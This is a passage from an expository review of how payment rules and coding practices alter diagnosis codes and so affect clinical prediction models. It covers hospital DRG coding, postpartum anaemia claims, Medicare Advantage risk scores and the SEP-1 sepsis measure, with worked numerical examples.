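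Average notes stayed the same for at least four months, so models that read the history and examination had more time before their inputs changed. But a gradual change may be harder to notice than a sudden one, because no single month stands out when developers monitor the model. For the invented patient, for example, the old rule could give a physician a financial reason to write "never smoked" even when smoking had no bearing on the visit. If physicians later record smoking only where it matters, the patients with an entry will differ from those who had one before, as will the patients without one, and a text model trained on the old notes would misread both groups.

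Visit level can also be the outcome label, as in a model that identifies complex patients so that a clinic can book them longer appointments. In the hand-surgery data, visits at level 4 or 5 rose from 7.9 to 50.8 percent, so a model calibrated in 2019 would have predicted less than a sixth of them two years later. Recalibration could correct the average risk but not the order of patients, because the woman with high blood pressure moves up a level and the patient with hay fever and a long note moves down. A clinic that wanted to forecast its billing would need a new model. If it wanted to find its sickest patients, the old model might rank them as well as before, even though it scored badly against the new codes.

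## Claims studies of hospital diagnosis coding

Physicians bill for visits by level, but a hospital's payment for an admission depends mainly on diagnoses. Researchers study hospital coding using claims, the bills that hospitals send to insurers. Claims cover millions of admissions but generally contain no laboratory results, so researchers can count how often coders recorded anaemia but not how many patients had it.

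### From a laboratory value to a higher payment

In a hypothetical case, a woman loses 1,100 millilitres of blood during a caesarean delivery. Her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, falls from 12.1 to 8.9 grams per decilitre. The physician writes "Hgb 8.9, start iron, repeat tomorrow" and names no diagnosis. If she has no other complication, the hospital bills the delivery in the lowest tier of its diagnosis-related group (DRG).

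A CDI specialist who reads the chart can send the physician a query. The specialist might list the blood loss, both haemoglobin values and the iron, ask which condition the physician was treating, and offer several answers, such as acute blood loss anaemia or an expected fall in haemoglobin of no clinical importance. If the physician chooses the anaemia diagnosis, a coder adds D62, the code for acute posthemorrhagic anaemia, and the stay moves up a tier.

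Cheryl Ericson, a CDI specialist, explains the rules for reporting complications in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*. CMS classes about a quarter of the more than 73,000 diagnosis codes as complications. Most of these, including D62, are in the lesser grade. A hospital may report such a condition only if it required evaluation, treatment, tests, a longer stay or extra nursing care. Ericson would not send a query about anaemia if staff had only run the routine daily blood count. Another specialist might ask about the same value, so the same patient could get the code at one hospital but not at another.

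One complication is usually enough to reach a payment tier, and a second of the same grade adds nothing to the payment. Hospitals therefore have the strongest incentive to find a diagnosis in patients with no other complication, who are probably healthier than those who already had the code. If hospitals respond to this incentive, the average risk of patients with the code will fall.

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scans notes, laboratory results and problem lists, then proposes diagnoses that could raise the DRG. Ericson points out that not every CDI department reviews maternity cases, whereas a program can check every haemoglobin value in the hospital. Wennberg and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 43 non-profit hospitals in which 45 percent were testing or fully using autonomous coding.

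Software that suggests diagnoses can change the information a diagnosis code gives a prediction model. When a physician records anaemia unprompted, the code indicates that the physician thought it important. If software proposes the diagnosis whenever haemoglobin falls below a limit, and physicians routinely accept, the code mostly repeats a laboratory value that the model may already use.

### Pneumonia and sepsis before AI coding

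Diagnosis coding changed long before hospitals had such software. Between 2003 and 2009, US coders listed pneumonia less often as the principal diagnosis, and sepsis and respiratory failure more often. *Pneumonia hospitalisations in Scotland following the introduction of pneumococcal conjugate vaccination* gives this change as a possible reason US pneumonia admissions appeared to fall so much after young children began to receive a new vaccine.

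Such a shift can make death rates fall without saving anyone. Suppose a region has 1,000 patients with pneumonia. Of these, 100 also have sepsis and a 30 percent risk of death, while the other 900 have a 5 percent risk. Another 200 patients have sepsis from other causes and a 40 percent risk. If coders move the 100 from pneumonia to sepsis, both groups appear to improve:

| Group | Deaths before recoding | Deaths after recoding |
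|---|---|---|
| Principal diagnosis of pneumonia | 75 of 1,000 (7.5%) | 45 of 900 (5.0%) |
| Principal diagnosis of sepsis | 80 of 200 (40%) | 110 of 300 (36.7%) |
| Both together | 155 of 1,200 | 155 of 1,200 |

A model trained on the old pneumonia group would overstate risk in the new one if its inputs could not distinguish the patients who had left. Researchers can reduce this problem by defining the group more broadly. *Individual and health system variation in rehospitalizations the year after pneumonia* also includes patients with a principal diagnosis of sepsis or respiratory failure if pneumonia appears as a secondary diagnosis. In the example, that rule would keep all 1,000 patients in the same group in both periods.

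Coders appear to have made a similar substitution for children with bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways. In *Trends in Hospital Costs and Levels of Services Provided for Children*, the share of these patients in the bronchiolitis DRG fell from 78.1 percent in 2010 to 59.3 percent in 2019, while the share in the respiratory failure DRG rose from 1.2 to 21.6 percent. The combined share of all other groups was stable. However, the same shift would occur if more children needed extra help with breathing, so the codes alone don't show how much of the change was relabelling.

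Researchers need clinical data to separate the two explanations. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* identified sepsis from clinical records and found that its incidence rose 2.8 percent a year between 2009 and 2018, while the incidence calculated from explicit sepsis codes fell 4.0 percent a year. Codes can also miss most cases. In *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, reviewers identified sepsis in 4.1 percent of patients hospitalized in 2019, while explicit codes identified it in 1.0 percent.

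Some researchers correct for such gaps with a fixed number. *Predicting sepsis mortality into an era of pandrug-resistant E. coli through modeling* compares Rhee and colleagues' count of US cases from electronic health records with a count from claims. It adds the average difference for 2009 to 2012, 401,671 cases, to every claims-based estimate. This assumes that the gap stays the same in other years, which the Hong Kong results give reason to doubt.

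The jump in US severe sepsis codes after CMS introduced new codes and payment groups suggests that payment can accelerate these shifts. Wennberg and colleagues also cite a study of 2012 to 2016, in which more admissions moved into the higher DRG tiers and payments rose without a matching increase in disease severity. They also cite federal inspectors, who found a sustained move towards higher-severity billing in Medicare from 2014 to 2019. Both periods ended before hospitals could use generative AI for coding, so a later rise in coded severity isn't by itself evidence that AI caused it.

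### Postpartum anaemia in Blue Cross claims

Wennberg and colleagues work with Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers. They examined commercial claims for hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025, including only diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) with severity tiers. At the 10 percent of hospitals with the largest increase, the share of admissions coded as complex (having a complication of either grade) rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent. At the other hospitals, it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 percent.

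Part of this contrast comes from the design, because hospitals selected for fast growth will show fast growth even if some of it is chance. The comparison also runs from a spring quarter to a winter quarter, and at the slower-growing hospitals complexity was higher each winter than in the following spring. The high-growth group still stands out when the comparison starts in the first quarter of 2023, with an increase over two years of 9.5 points, compared with 2.0 at the other hospitals.

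Wennberg and colleagues then compared a sharp rise in D62 anaemia codes among maternity admissions with the use of transfusions, a common treatment for severe blood loss that is recorded separately in claims. At hospitals where the share of maternity patients with the code grew by at least 30 percent, that share rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent, while transfusions rose from 0.8 to 1.2 percent of admissions. The table assumes that every patient who received a transfusion also had the code.

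| Per 1,000 maternity admissions at high-growth hospitals | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the anaemia code | 40 | 123 |
| Patients with a transfusion | 8 | 12 |
| Coded patients without a transfusion | 32 | 111 |
| Transfused share of coded patients | 20% | 9.8% |

The shares in the last row would be lower if some transfused patients lacked the code. Only 4 of the 83 additional coded patients per 1,000 can be matched to additional transfusions.

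The transfusion rate rose by half, from 0.8 to 1.2 percent, although Wennberg and colleagues call it relatively flat. More women may have bled heavily, or staff may have recorded transfusions more completely. Even so, if coded anaemia had risen in the same proportion, it would have reached 6.0 percent instead of 12.3.

Some of the remaining increase could have come from hospitals belatedly correcting under-recording. The high-growth hospitals started at about half the 7.9 percent recorded elsewhere. Reaching the other hospitals' final rate of 8.2 percent would account for about half of their rise, but it would not explain why they ended well above that rate.

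The insurer also audited maternity charts at one hospital system, where the share of maternity admissions with the code rose from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. The insurer had its own obstetrician review the charts and reported that under 20 percent of cases met established clinical criteria for postpartum anaemia. If the audited charts were typical of 2024, at most 4.7 percent of maternity admissions had a valid code. That limit is above the 2.9 percent coded in 2022, so the system may have missed some real anaemia before it began to overcode.

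This is the study's strongest evidence that the records changed more than the patients did, because reviewers compared the codes with the charts. But the system was one of the largest outliers in the country, and the insurer that judged whether the codes were valid might have to pay for them. An independent review of haemoglobin values at a random sample of hospitals would show how far the result applies elsewhere.

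### The cost estimates and the hospitals' reply

Wennberg and colleagues estimated the cost of coding changes by comparing actual spending in 2024–2025 with what insurers would have paid if the mix of complex and simple admissions had stayed as it was in 2022–2023. For example, if complex stays cost $5,000 more than simple ones and their share of 1,000 admissions rises from 50 to 55 percent, the estimated cost is $250,000. The estimate would be the same if the 50 additional patients really were sicker, so it is only as reliable as the evidence that care did not change. The researchers examined that evidence in detail for one diagnosis.

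The researchers estimated that the anaemia code added $22 million to maternity spending over the study period. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the same amount for one year. The researchers also estimated that coding intensity caused about a fifth of a 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024, or roughly 1.8 percentage points.

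In September 2026 the association published a larger estimate of $942 million, which TechRadar's *Hospital AI use is causing medical bills to soar* describes as additional spending in 2024 and 2025 compared with the year before. Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* reports that complex cases rose from 37 percent of inpatient cases at the start of 2023 to 40 percent at the end of 2025, and that secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of the total. That $653 million comes to roughly $11,800 for each of the approximately 55,000 additional complex cases.

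The September analysis also covered bowel surgery, where the evidence is broader than the transfusion comparison. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* reports that at the hospitals with the fastest coding growth, more bowel operations were coded as complex, while intensive-care use, transfusions, repeat operations and lengths of stay were similar or lower. Sicker patients would usually need more of at least some of these. But better surgical care could reduce all of them, so they don't directly measure how ill patients were on arrival.

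Hospitals dispute the conclusion. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which predates the September estimate, attributes much of the growth in coding intensity to an ageing population, more chronic disease and the move of simpler care to outpatient clinics. It cites a rise of about 5 percent in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence. That index is normally the average weight of a hospital's DRGs. It cannot settle the question because it rises when coders record more complications, whether or not patients are sicker.

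Ageing and the move to outpatient care are plausible reasons for a gradual national rise. They are poor explanations for the rise in coded postpartum anaemia, because new mothers are not an ageing group and most births still take place in hospital. They also don't explain why use of the code tripled at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

The objection to the transfusion test is stronger. In *Payer study* (2026), published by HFMA, an association of healthcare finance professionals, Shawn Stack notes that physicians often treat postpartum anaemia with iron, medication or observation. The claims support him, since even at hospitals whose coding barely changed, at most about 14 percent of patients with the code can have received a transfusion. A missing transfusion is weak evidence against an individual diagnosis, but the objection doesn't explain why the number of diagnoses without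 a transfusion rose so quickly.

Ericson suggests another cause: national safety measures on heavy bleeding in childbirth may have made staff more alert to it. That would be a change in recognition rather than billing, but the shift in documentation would still affect a model that used the code. She also concedes that some consulting companies have stretched the definition of reportable anaemia.

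Both sides have money at stake, since insurers pay less if a diagnosis is rejected and hospitals receive more if it stands. The hospital association also points to insurers' own coding in Medicare Advantage, but that does not bear on whether these anaemia codes are valid. Vendors say that their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*), though one vendor that Wennberg and colleagues cite advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent. This shows a financial motive, but it does not show that the coding is wrong, because correct coding can also bring in money.

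The evidence that AI caused the increase is much weaker than the evidence that coding changed. The association relied on public announcements by hospitals and vendors to infer which hospitals used AI. These do not show when a department began using a tool, whether the tool proposed the anaemia code, or whether physicians accepted the code. Hospitals without an announcement may have used similar software. The association also reports that one facility's complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after its AI announcement, compared with 0.9 percent at others in its state, but a single facility may differ from the others for many reasons.

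The timing doesn't closely fit AI adoption either. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022 to 2023 as a baseline before significant adoption, but by the last quarter of 2023 the high-growth hospitals had already gained 7.4 of their eventual 13 points. Ordinary CDI staff, consultants or a new query policy could have produced at least that part of the increase. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, told reporters that there "may be an element of correct coding", but she considered technology-enabled upcoding more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). To test the software's role, researchers would need its logs and the dates when each hospital or ward started using it.

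### Predictors, outcome labels and expected deaths

None of these claims analyses tested a prediction model, but the maternity figures show how a model that isn't updated could fail. A model that predicted transfusion from the anaemia code alone would have no practical use, because coders assign the code after the stay, but it can serve as an example because figures for both are available. Trained on the 2022 figures in the table, it would predict a 20 percent risk for patients with the code and zero for the others. In early 2025 its mean prediction would be 2.5 percent, about twice the actual transfusion rate of 1.2 percent. Its AUROC would fall only from 0.98 to 0.94.

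A model that counts coded comorbidities, the other illnesses a patient has, can make the same mistake across many diagnoses. More complete coding may still help after developers refit the model, if the added diagnoses are real. If software or reviewers add diagnoses that patients don't have, refitting corrects the average risk but leaves a weaker predictor.

When codes serve as the outcome label, the errors can be in the opposite direction. In Hong Kong, sepsis in clinical records rose 21 percent between 2009 and 2018, from 623 to 756 cases per 100,000 people, while explicitly coded sepsis fell 4.0 percent a year, or about 31 percent in total. A model that matched the coded count in 2009 and then correctly followed the illness would have predicted about 75 percent more cases in 2018 than coders recorded. A hospital that judged the model by the codes would conclude that it had become badly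 calibrated.

The choice of codes also changes which patients are counted as having severe sepsis. In *Use of explicit ICD9-CM codes to identify adult severe sepsis*, 54.5 percent of patients with an explicit code for severe sepsis died in hospital, compared with 29.4 percent of those identified by a combination of codes. Mortality also fell at different rates, by 3.5 percent a year in the first group and 8.1 percent in the second. A model trained on one group would need recalibration before being applied to the other, even if documentation stayed the same.

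Hospital ratings often depend on expected-mortality models, which estimate how many patients would be expected to die given their recorded illnesses. The rating is the ratio of observed to expected deaths. Suppose such a model gives patients with a certain comorbidity code a 10 percent risk of death and everyone else 4 percent. A hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 of them with the code, and 52 die, which matches the model's estimate. A clinical documentation improvement (CDI) program then adds the code to 200 more patients whose real risk is 4 percent.

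| | Before CDI | After CDI, old model | Hospital without CDI, refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the code | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Model's risk with the code | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Model's risk without it | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Expected deaths | 52 | 64 | 46 |
| Observed deaths | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Observed / expected | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.13 |

The first hospital seems to have prevented a fifth of its expected deaths. If the agency refits the model on records from hospitals with CDI, the risk it assigns to the code falls to 7 percent. An identical hospital that kept its old coding habits then appears to have 13 percent more deaths than expected. Shine (2012), in *Risk-Adjusted Mortality*, argues that documentation and the severity of patients' illnesses affect the ratio of observed to expected deaths more than the quality of care does.

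*Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* found that the national ratio of observed to expected deaths fell by 24 percent over five and a half years. Observed deaths fell and expected deaths rose, and the study attributes part of the rise in expected deaths to more coded comorbidities. Some of the improvement was probably real. *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* found that new ways of coding sepsis in England changed the recorded mix of illnesses and which patients counted as sepsis cases, which altered the expected death rate.

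The effect can be small. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* examined English hospital trusts that had received warnings about high death rates. After alerts for heart attacks and sepsis, most trusts appeared to change some of their data. This recoding lowered both average observed and expected deaths but slightly raised the relative risk, by 1 to 5 percent, so it could not explain the trusts' later improvement.

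*Resident-Led Clinical Documentation Improvement in Cardiology* comes closest to testing a model before and after the launch of a CDI program. Physicians in training led a program to record the stage of heart failure, the severity of cardiogenic shock (in which the heart pumps too little blood for the organs) and the type of acute coronary syndrome. The service's mortality index, which compares observed with expected deaths, improved by 30.7 percent.

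This index is also a crude measure of calibration, because a ratio below 1 means the risk model predicts too many deaths. If patients had died at the same rate as before, a 30.7 percent fall in the index would mean the model's average predicted risk had risen by 44 percent. The study describes more accurate documentation as a primary mechanism, but it had no comparison group, so better care or a change in patients could have contributed. The index also cannot show whether the model still ranked patients correctly by risk. A stronger test would report observed and expected deaths separately, keep the model's weights fixed, and compare the cardiology service with similar services that had not yet started the program.

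## Comparisons of diagnosis coding in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare

An extra diagnosis can raise a Medicare Advantage plan's monthly payments for a member for a whole year, whereas a hospital gains from it only once, on the bill for that stay. The formula behind those monthly payments is a prediction model that CMS fits to the claims of people in traditional Medicare. Each year, CMS applies the model to people in private plans, of whom there were about 34.9 million in 2025.

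### From diagnosis codes to a payment

The formula predicts a person's Medicare spending in one year from the diagnoses recorded the year before. Within a family of related hierarchical condition categories (HCCs), only the most severe one counts. The risk score is a sum:

score = age and sex + condition categories + terms for certain combinations and for the number of categories

CMS estimates a coefficient for each term and scales the scores so that the average person in traditional Medicare has a score of 1.0.

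MedPAC uses the example of an 80-year-old man who isn't eligible for Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It gives the 2022 coefficients in dollars. The last row below converts them to a score, using an invented round figure for average spending.

| | Diabetes only | Diabetes and vascular disease |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | $6,726 | $6,726 |
| Diabetes without complications (HCC 19) | $1,284 | $1,284 |
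| Vascular disease (HCC 108) | – | $3,620 |
| Annual payment | $8,010 | $11,630 |
| Risk score, if average spending were $12,000 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

The second diagnosis raises the payment by 45 percent, whether or not the man's care costs more. Since 2018 the law has required CMS to reduce all private-plan scores by at least about 5.9 percent to allow for differences in coding. After that reduction, the diagnosis still adds about $3,400 a year to the payment.

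The coefficients are also too high for the way plans code. Physicians in traditional Medicare have little financial reason to list every diagnosis. If they leave one out, the fitting procedure attributes the cost of treating it to the patient's other characteristics, which inflates their coefficients. A plan that records diagnoses more fully is then paid the inflated amounts for more codes.

### Chart reviews and health risk assessments

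Plans have several ways to find unrecorded diagnoses. They can search their own data for clues, such as an insulin prescription for a member with no diabetes code, and pay physicians to confirm the suspected condition. In a chart review, the plan's staff or contractors check medical records for diagnoses missing from the data already sent to Medicare. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* reports that reviewers sometimes use AI tools, and that chart reviews add codes that raise the payment for one in six members.

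A health risk assessment is a structured interview about a member's health, conducted at an annual wellness visit or during a home visit that the plan arranges. It can identify a neglected illness, but some answers rely on the member's memory, and the member may report a condition that ended years ago.

In the 2022 records, MedPAC found 9.0 million cases where a member's diagnosis category was supported only by a chart review and 5.7 million where it was supported only by a health risk assessment. Together these cases added about $34 billion to payments in 2023, or 8 percent of the total, and accounted for about half of the difference in coding between private plans and traditional Medicare. The members may well have had the conditions, but no physician or hospital recorded treating them for those conditions that year, so the codes may predict future care less well than the same codes from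 an ordinary visit.

### How much higher plan scores are

Comparing average risk scores between the two programs doesn't isolate differences in coding, because healthier or sicker people may choose private plans. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by studying whole markets. When people move between programs, the average health of all the seniors in a county stays the same, so their average score should too. Suppose private plans record 10 percent more risk for the same person, and their share of a county's seniors rises from 20 to 40 percent in a year. If their members are of average health, the county's average score rises from 1.02 to 1.04. Without a coding difference, it would stay at 1.00 regardless of the health of the people who switched.

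Geruso and Layton found that diagnosis-based scores rose as private plans gained market share. They estimated that private plan members' scores were 6 to 16 percent higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The difference was larger where insurers and medical practices were more closely integrated, which fits the idea that insurers need physicians' cooperation to obtain codes. The estimate would be too high if seniors' health worsened fastest in the counties where private plans grew fastest.

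MedPAC uses a simpler method. It compares people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status (such as living in a nursing home), assumes that similar groups are equally ill on average, and attributes the remaining difference in scores to coding. Its estimates have fallen sharply:

| MedPAC's estimate | For 2025, published in 2025 | For 2025, revised in 2026 | For 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
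| Plan scores above comparable scores in traditional Medicare | 16% | 12% | 10% |
| Total payments above what traditional Medicare would have spent | 20% | 17% | 14% |

MedPAC projects that coding will leave scores about 4 percent too high in 2026 even after the 5.9 percent reduction, at a cost of $22 billion. It attributes most of the remaining overpayment to the kind of people who join private plans. Almost all of the revision for 2025 came from new data, which showed that the new formula had a larger effect and coding grew more slowly than MedPAC had assumed.

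Insurers dispute these figures. AHIP (2025), their trade association, argued that CMS effectively rebutted MedPAC by keeping the payment reduction at the legal minimum. This argument is weak because CMS has never exceeded the minimum, and its payment decision doesn't measure the difference in coding. Buck (2026) makes a stronger argument in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry-backed Better Medicare Alliance, citing an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5 to 2 percent. An insurer-side statement in Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* adds that MedPAC ignores the program's value to members, but that has no bearing on whether the codes are comparable.

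The method's main weakness is its assumption that plan members and people in traditional Medicare are equally healthy. MedPAC (2026) lists this as a limitation in a conference presentation, since the method would count any extra illness among plan members as a difference in coding. Chernew and Masi, responding to the industry's objections for the health-policy centre USC Schaeffer, accept that the difference is hard to estimate and that researchers should compare methods. Several already have. According to MedPAC, a study of people who switched from traditional Medicare to private plans estimated the difference at 18.6 percent in 2021, and another using plans' own visit records estimated it at 17.4 percent. Both are slightly above MedPAC's estimate for that year.

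Measurements that don't depend on billing codes are better evidence. MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues (2025) that used laboratory data and medical records and adjusted for age and sex. It found that diabetes was more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, but obesity, high blood pressure, high blood lipids and chronic kidney disease were not. Yet Kronick and colleagues found that plans reported obesity 96 percent more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56 percent more often. Meyers and colleagues found that after physicians joined corporate primary care practices, plan members' risk scores rose 25 percent within two years, without a matching rise in the members' use of care or in scores based on their prescriptions. It is very hard to explain all of this by sicker patients, so the records differ by more than the patients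 do, although the exact percentage remains uncertain.

### The change from version 24 to version 28

CMS responded to the coding gap by gradually replacing version 24 of the HCC model with version 28, which determined a third of each payment in 2024, two thirds in 2025 and all of it in 2026. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding* explains that CMS rebuilt the categories around the current ICD-10 diagnosis codes and removed several diagnoses whose coding varied a lot. One was angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart), which plans coded far more often than traditional Medicare did. CMS also gave diabetes the same coefficient with or without complications, because plans recorded the complicated forms far more often.

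A physician may still record angina, but the code no longer adds to the score. A patient's score can therefore change even when the recorded diagnoses stay the same. For a hypothetical patient with a base score of 0.50, the old formula adds 0.10 for simple diabetes, 0.30 for complicated diabetes and 0.14 for angina. The new formula adds 0.17 for either form of diabetes and nothing for angina.

| What the record contains | Old formula | New formula |
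|---|---|---|
| Simple diabetes | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Complicated diabetes and angina | 0.94 | 0.67 |

If the physician adds diagnoses while the old formula applies, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.94. If CMS then changes the formula, the score falls to 0.67, even though the patient and the record haven't changed. An analyst who sees only the scores might conclude that the patient got worse and then recovered.

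MedPAC separated the effect of the formula from that of changes in recorded diagnoses by calculating 2024 scores under both versions. Plan scores exceeded those in traditional Medicare by about 18 percent under version 24 and 9 percent under version 28. The formula alone explains the difference between these two figures, because the year and the members were the same. Under version 24 alone, the coding difference grew by 0.7 percentage points from 2023 to 2024, which reflects changes in recorded diagnoses. The drop in MedPAC's headline estimate over the same period, from 17 to 14 percent, therefore doesn't mean that plans recorded fewer diagnoses.

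The effect also depended on which diagnoses a plan had favoured. Three organizations had almost the same coding difference under version 24, between 14.5 and 14.9 percent, but under version 28 their differences were 8.6, 0.5 and 11.8 percent. A single correction factor for the new version would have been badly wrong for at least one of them.

Plans can respond to a new payment formula by looking for the diagnoses that still raise payments. MedPAC found that coding differences grew faster in 2014 and 2015, while CMS was phasing in an earlier version of the formula that also removed diagnoses. MedPAC's projection for 2026 does not explicitly account for such a response.

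### Medicare's decisions for 2027

In January 2026 CMS proposed to refit the formula to more recent data and to stop counting diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews, meaning those the plan hasn't tied to a record of a visit. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), published in April, adopted the chart review change but not the refit. Version 28 keeps its existing coefficients in 2027, and the reduction for coding stays at 5.9 percent.

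Plans sent 88.8 million unlinked chart reviews in 2023, and CMS could not match about 85 percent of them to a visit using the member, billing provider and approximate date. CMS made an exception to its exclusion of diagnoses from unlinked reviews for members who switch from another insurer's private plan, because the new plan may not have the old visit records. It still counts diagnoses from linked chart reviews and health risk assessments.

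The effect on scores will depend on how many diagnoses the plans can link to a visit and resubmit. Fiedler (2026) cites an estimate that unlinked reviews raised average plan scores by 1.8 percent in 2021. He suggests that CMS's forecast assumes insurers will recover only a small fraction of the excluded diagnoses. To a developer using data from these payment files, the rule could make illnesses seem to disappear in 2027, even if physicians' notes and the coefficients do not change.

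CMS postponed the refit to give plans time to adjust to version 28, but acknowledged that a formula becomes less accurate as it ages. In CMS's figures, the average score in traditional Medicare under the unchanged version 28 formula rose 8 percent, from 0.968 in 2021 to 1.045 in 2025. CMS attributes such trends to changes in both population and coding, and some of the early rise was a recovery from the pandemic. CMS (2026) expected the coding trend to add 2.45 percent to plan members' scores in 2027.

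CMS corrects for the drift by dividing every score by a normalization factor, 1.079 for 2027, which is meant to bring the average in traditional Medicare back to 1.0. This leaves the relative weights of the diagnoses unchanged, so people whose conditions coders now record more freely may still have scores that are too high compared with everyone else's.

### Using a claims model under another payer or version

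The same problems can affect a hospital or insurer that predicts admissions from diagnosis codes. Suppose that traditional Medicare and two Medicare Advantage plans each cover 1,000 people, 200 of whom have chronic kidney disease. The 100 people with more serious disease have a 20 percent chance of admission next year, the 100 with milder disease have a 10 percent chance, and everyone else has a 5 percent chance. Physicians in traditional Medicare record only the serious cases, and a developer trains a model on their claims. The first Medicare Advantage plan records both the serious and the milder cases. The second records the serious cases but not the milder ones, and wrongly gives the code to 100 people without the disease.

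| | Traditional Medicare | Plan that adds the milder cases | Plan that adds wrong codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the code | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| True risk with the code | 20% | 15% | 12.5% |
| True risk without it | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Admissions the model predicts | 70 | 84 | 84 |
| Actual admissions | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The model predicts about a fifth too many admissions at both plans, so calibration alone doesn't distinguish them. Its ranking, however, improves at the plan with fuller records and worsens at the plan with wrong codes. If the developer instead trains the model at the plan with fuller records and uses it in traditional Medicare, it would predict too few admissions, 60 instead of 70.

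A new version of the formula directly affects only models that use its categories or score. If a clinic offered extra support to patients with a score above 0.9, the invented patient with complicated diabetes and angina would lose that support under the new formula. A model that uses the original diagnosis codes would be unaffected until plans changed which diagnoses they looked for.

MedPAC's work on who joins private plans comes close to a direct test of transfer between payers. It examined people who later left traditional Medicare for a private plan, using their spending and diagnoses from before the switch, when plan coding could not have affected their records. MedPAC then estimated how the pattern would have changed over time and extended the result to other members. It estimated that in 2023, members would have cost traditional Medicare 9 percent less than the formula predicted from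 traditional coding. The formula therefore overpredicted by about 10 percent even without plan coding. Plan coding raised scores a further 17 percent, bringing the total overprediction to about 29 percent before the legal reduction. A substantial part of the error thus comes from differences in who joins the plans rather than from documentation.

These are estimates of average spending, and they don't show whether the formula still ranked members correctly. The outcome label can also change between payers. MedPAC considers plans' records of care incomplete, so a model could appear to overpredict admissions partly because some are missing from the data. Plans may also prevent some admissions by managing care more tightly.

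### Whether fuller coding improves prediction

The best argument for fuller coding is that a model can't use an illness that nobody records. In the example of the plan that records the milder kidney cases, the model would assign the correct risks of 15 and 5 percent after a refit and keep its better ranking.

As with hospital codes, the added diagnoses have to be real, and Medicare's audits give some reason to doubt that they all are. MedPAC cites summaries of 90 audits covering 2011 to 2013, 71 of which found net overpayments because medical records did not support enough of the diagnoses. Unsupported codes also occur in traditional Medicare, so the audits don't show what share of plans' additional codes is wrong. The corporate practices are a more direct reason for concern, because a 25 percent rise in scores without any more care or medication would have made a model of future spending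 less accurate unless its developers refitted it.

CMS's abandoned refit offers a limited test of fuller coding within traditional Medicare, where coding intensity also rose between 2019 and 2024. CMS names that rise as the main reason the coefficients changed. Those for lung and kidney conditions, for example, fell by about 14 percent on average, as one would expect if coders had begun to include milder cases. Yet the old and new formulas were similarly accurate by the standard measures. Five years of fuller coding had changed how much a diagnosis added to predicted spending without making spending noticeably easier to predict, although the pandemic and new treatments also changed spending in those years and could have hidden a small gain in accuracy.

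## Natural experiments with quality measures and financial incentives

Payment rules can also change which tests clinicians order. A quality measure scores care, for example by the share of patients who received a certain test in time. If the score affects a hospital's income or reputation, staff have a reason to order the test even for patients who don't worry them. Like the visit-coding reforms, such measures often start or end on a known date, so researchers can compare the periods before and after.

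### The orders and entries that SEP-1 requires

SEP-1 is Medicare's quality measure for severe sepsis and septic shock. Since October 2015, CMS has required hospitals to report how often they complete a fixed set of steps, known as a bundle. Two of the steps are tests. Lactate is a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and a blood culture is a sample that the laboratory keeps in bottles to see whether microbes grow. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, list these requirements:

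| Deadline after the clock starts | Steps |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | Measure lactate, draw blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics; give a large volume of fluid if blood pressure is low or lactate is at least 4.0 mmol/L |
| 6 hours | Measure lactate again if the first value was above 2.0; in septic shock, give drugs that raise blood pressure and document a reassessment |

A case fails if any step is missed. Timing starts when a clinician documents severe sepsis or when the patient meets the last clinical criterion, according to Staten Island EM's *CMS Severe Sepsis/Septic Shock Quick Reference*, a guide for emergency staff. The starting time therefore depends partly on the notes, and Rhee and colleagues report that reviewers often disagree about it.

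Suppose a woman with pneumonia meets the criteria at 2 p.m. Her physician thinks she looks well and would not otherwise measure lactate, but orders the test because SEP-1 requires it. The result is 2.4, so the rule requires a second test by 8 p.m. Before SEP-1, a second order might have meant that someone was worried about her, but under SEP-1 it may mean only that the first value was above 2.0, which a model can already get from the first result.

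Hospitals build these steps into their software. *Improving CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle Compliance With Additional Documentation Measures* (Nassem, 2025) describes a community teaching hospital with 57 percent compliance that introduced a sepsis macro (prewritten note text) and order set, followed by staff education and a compulsory paper form. The measure can also prompt entries about tests that nobody performed. Under Quality Reporting Center guidance (2019), a documented refusal of a blood culture counts as a contraindication to care, so staff have a reason to record it.

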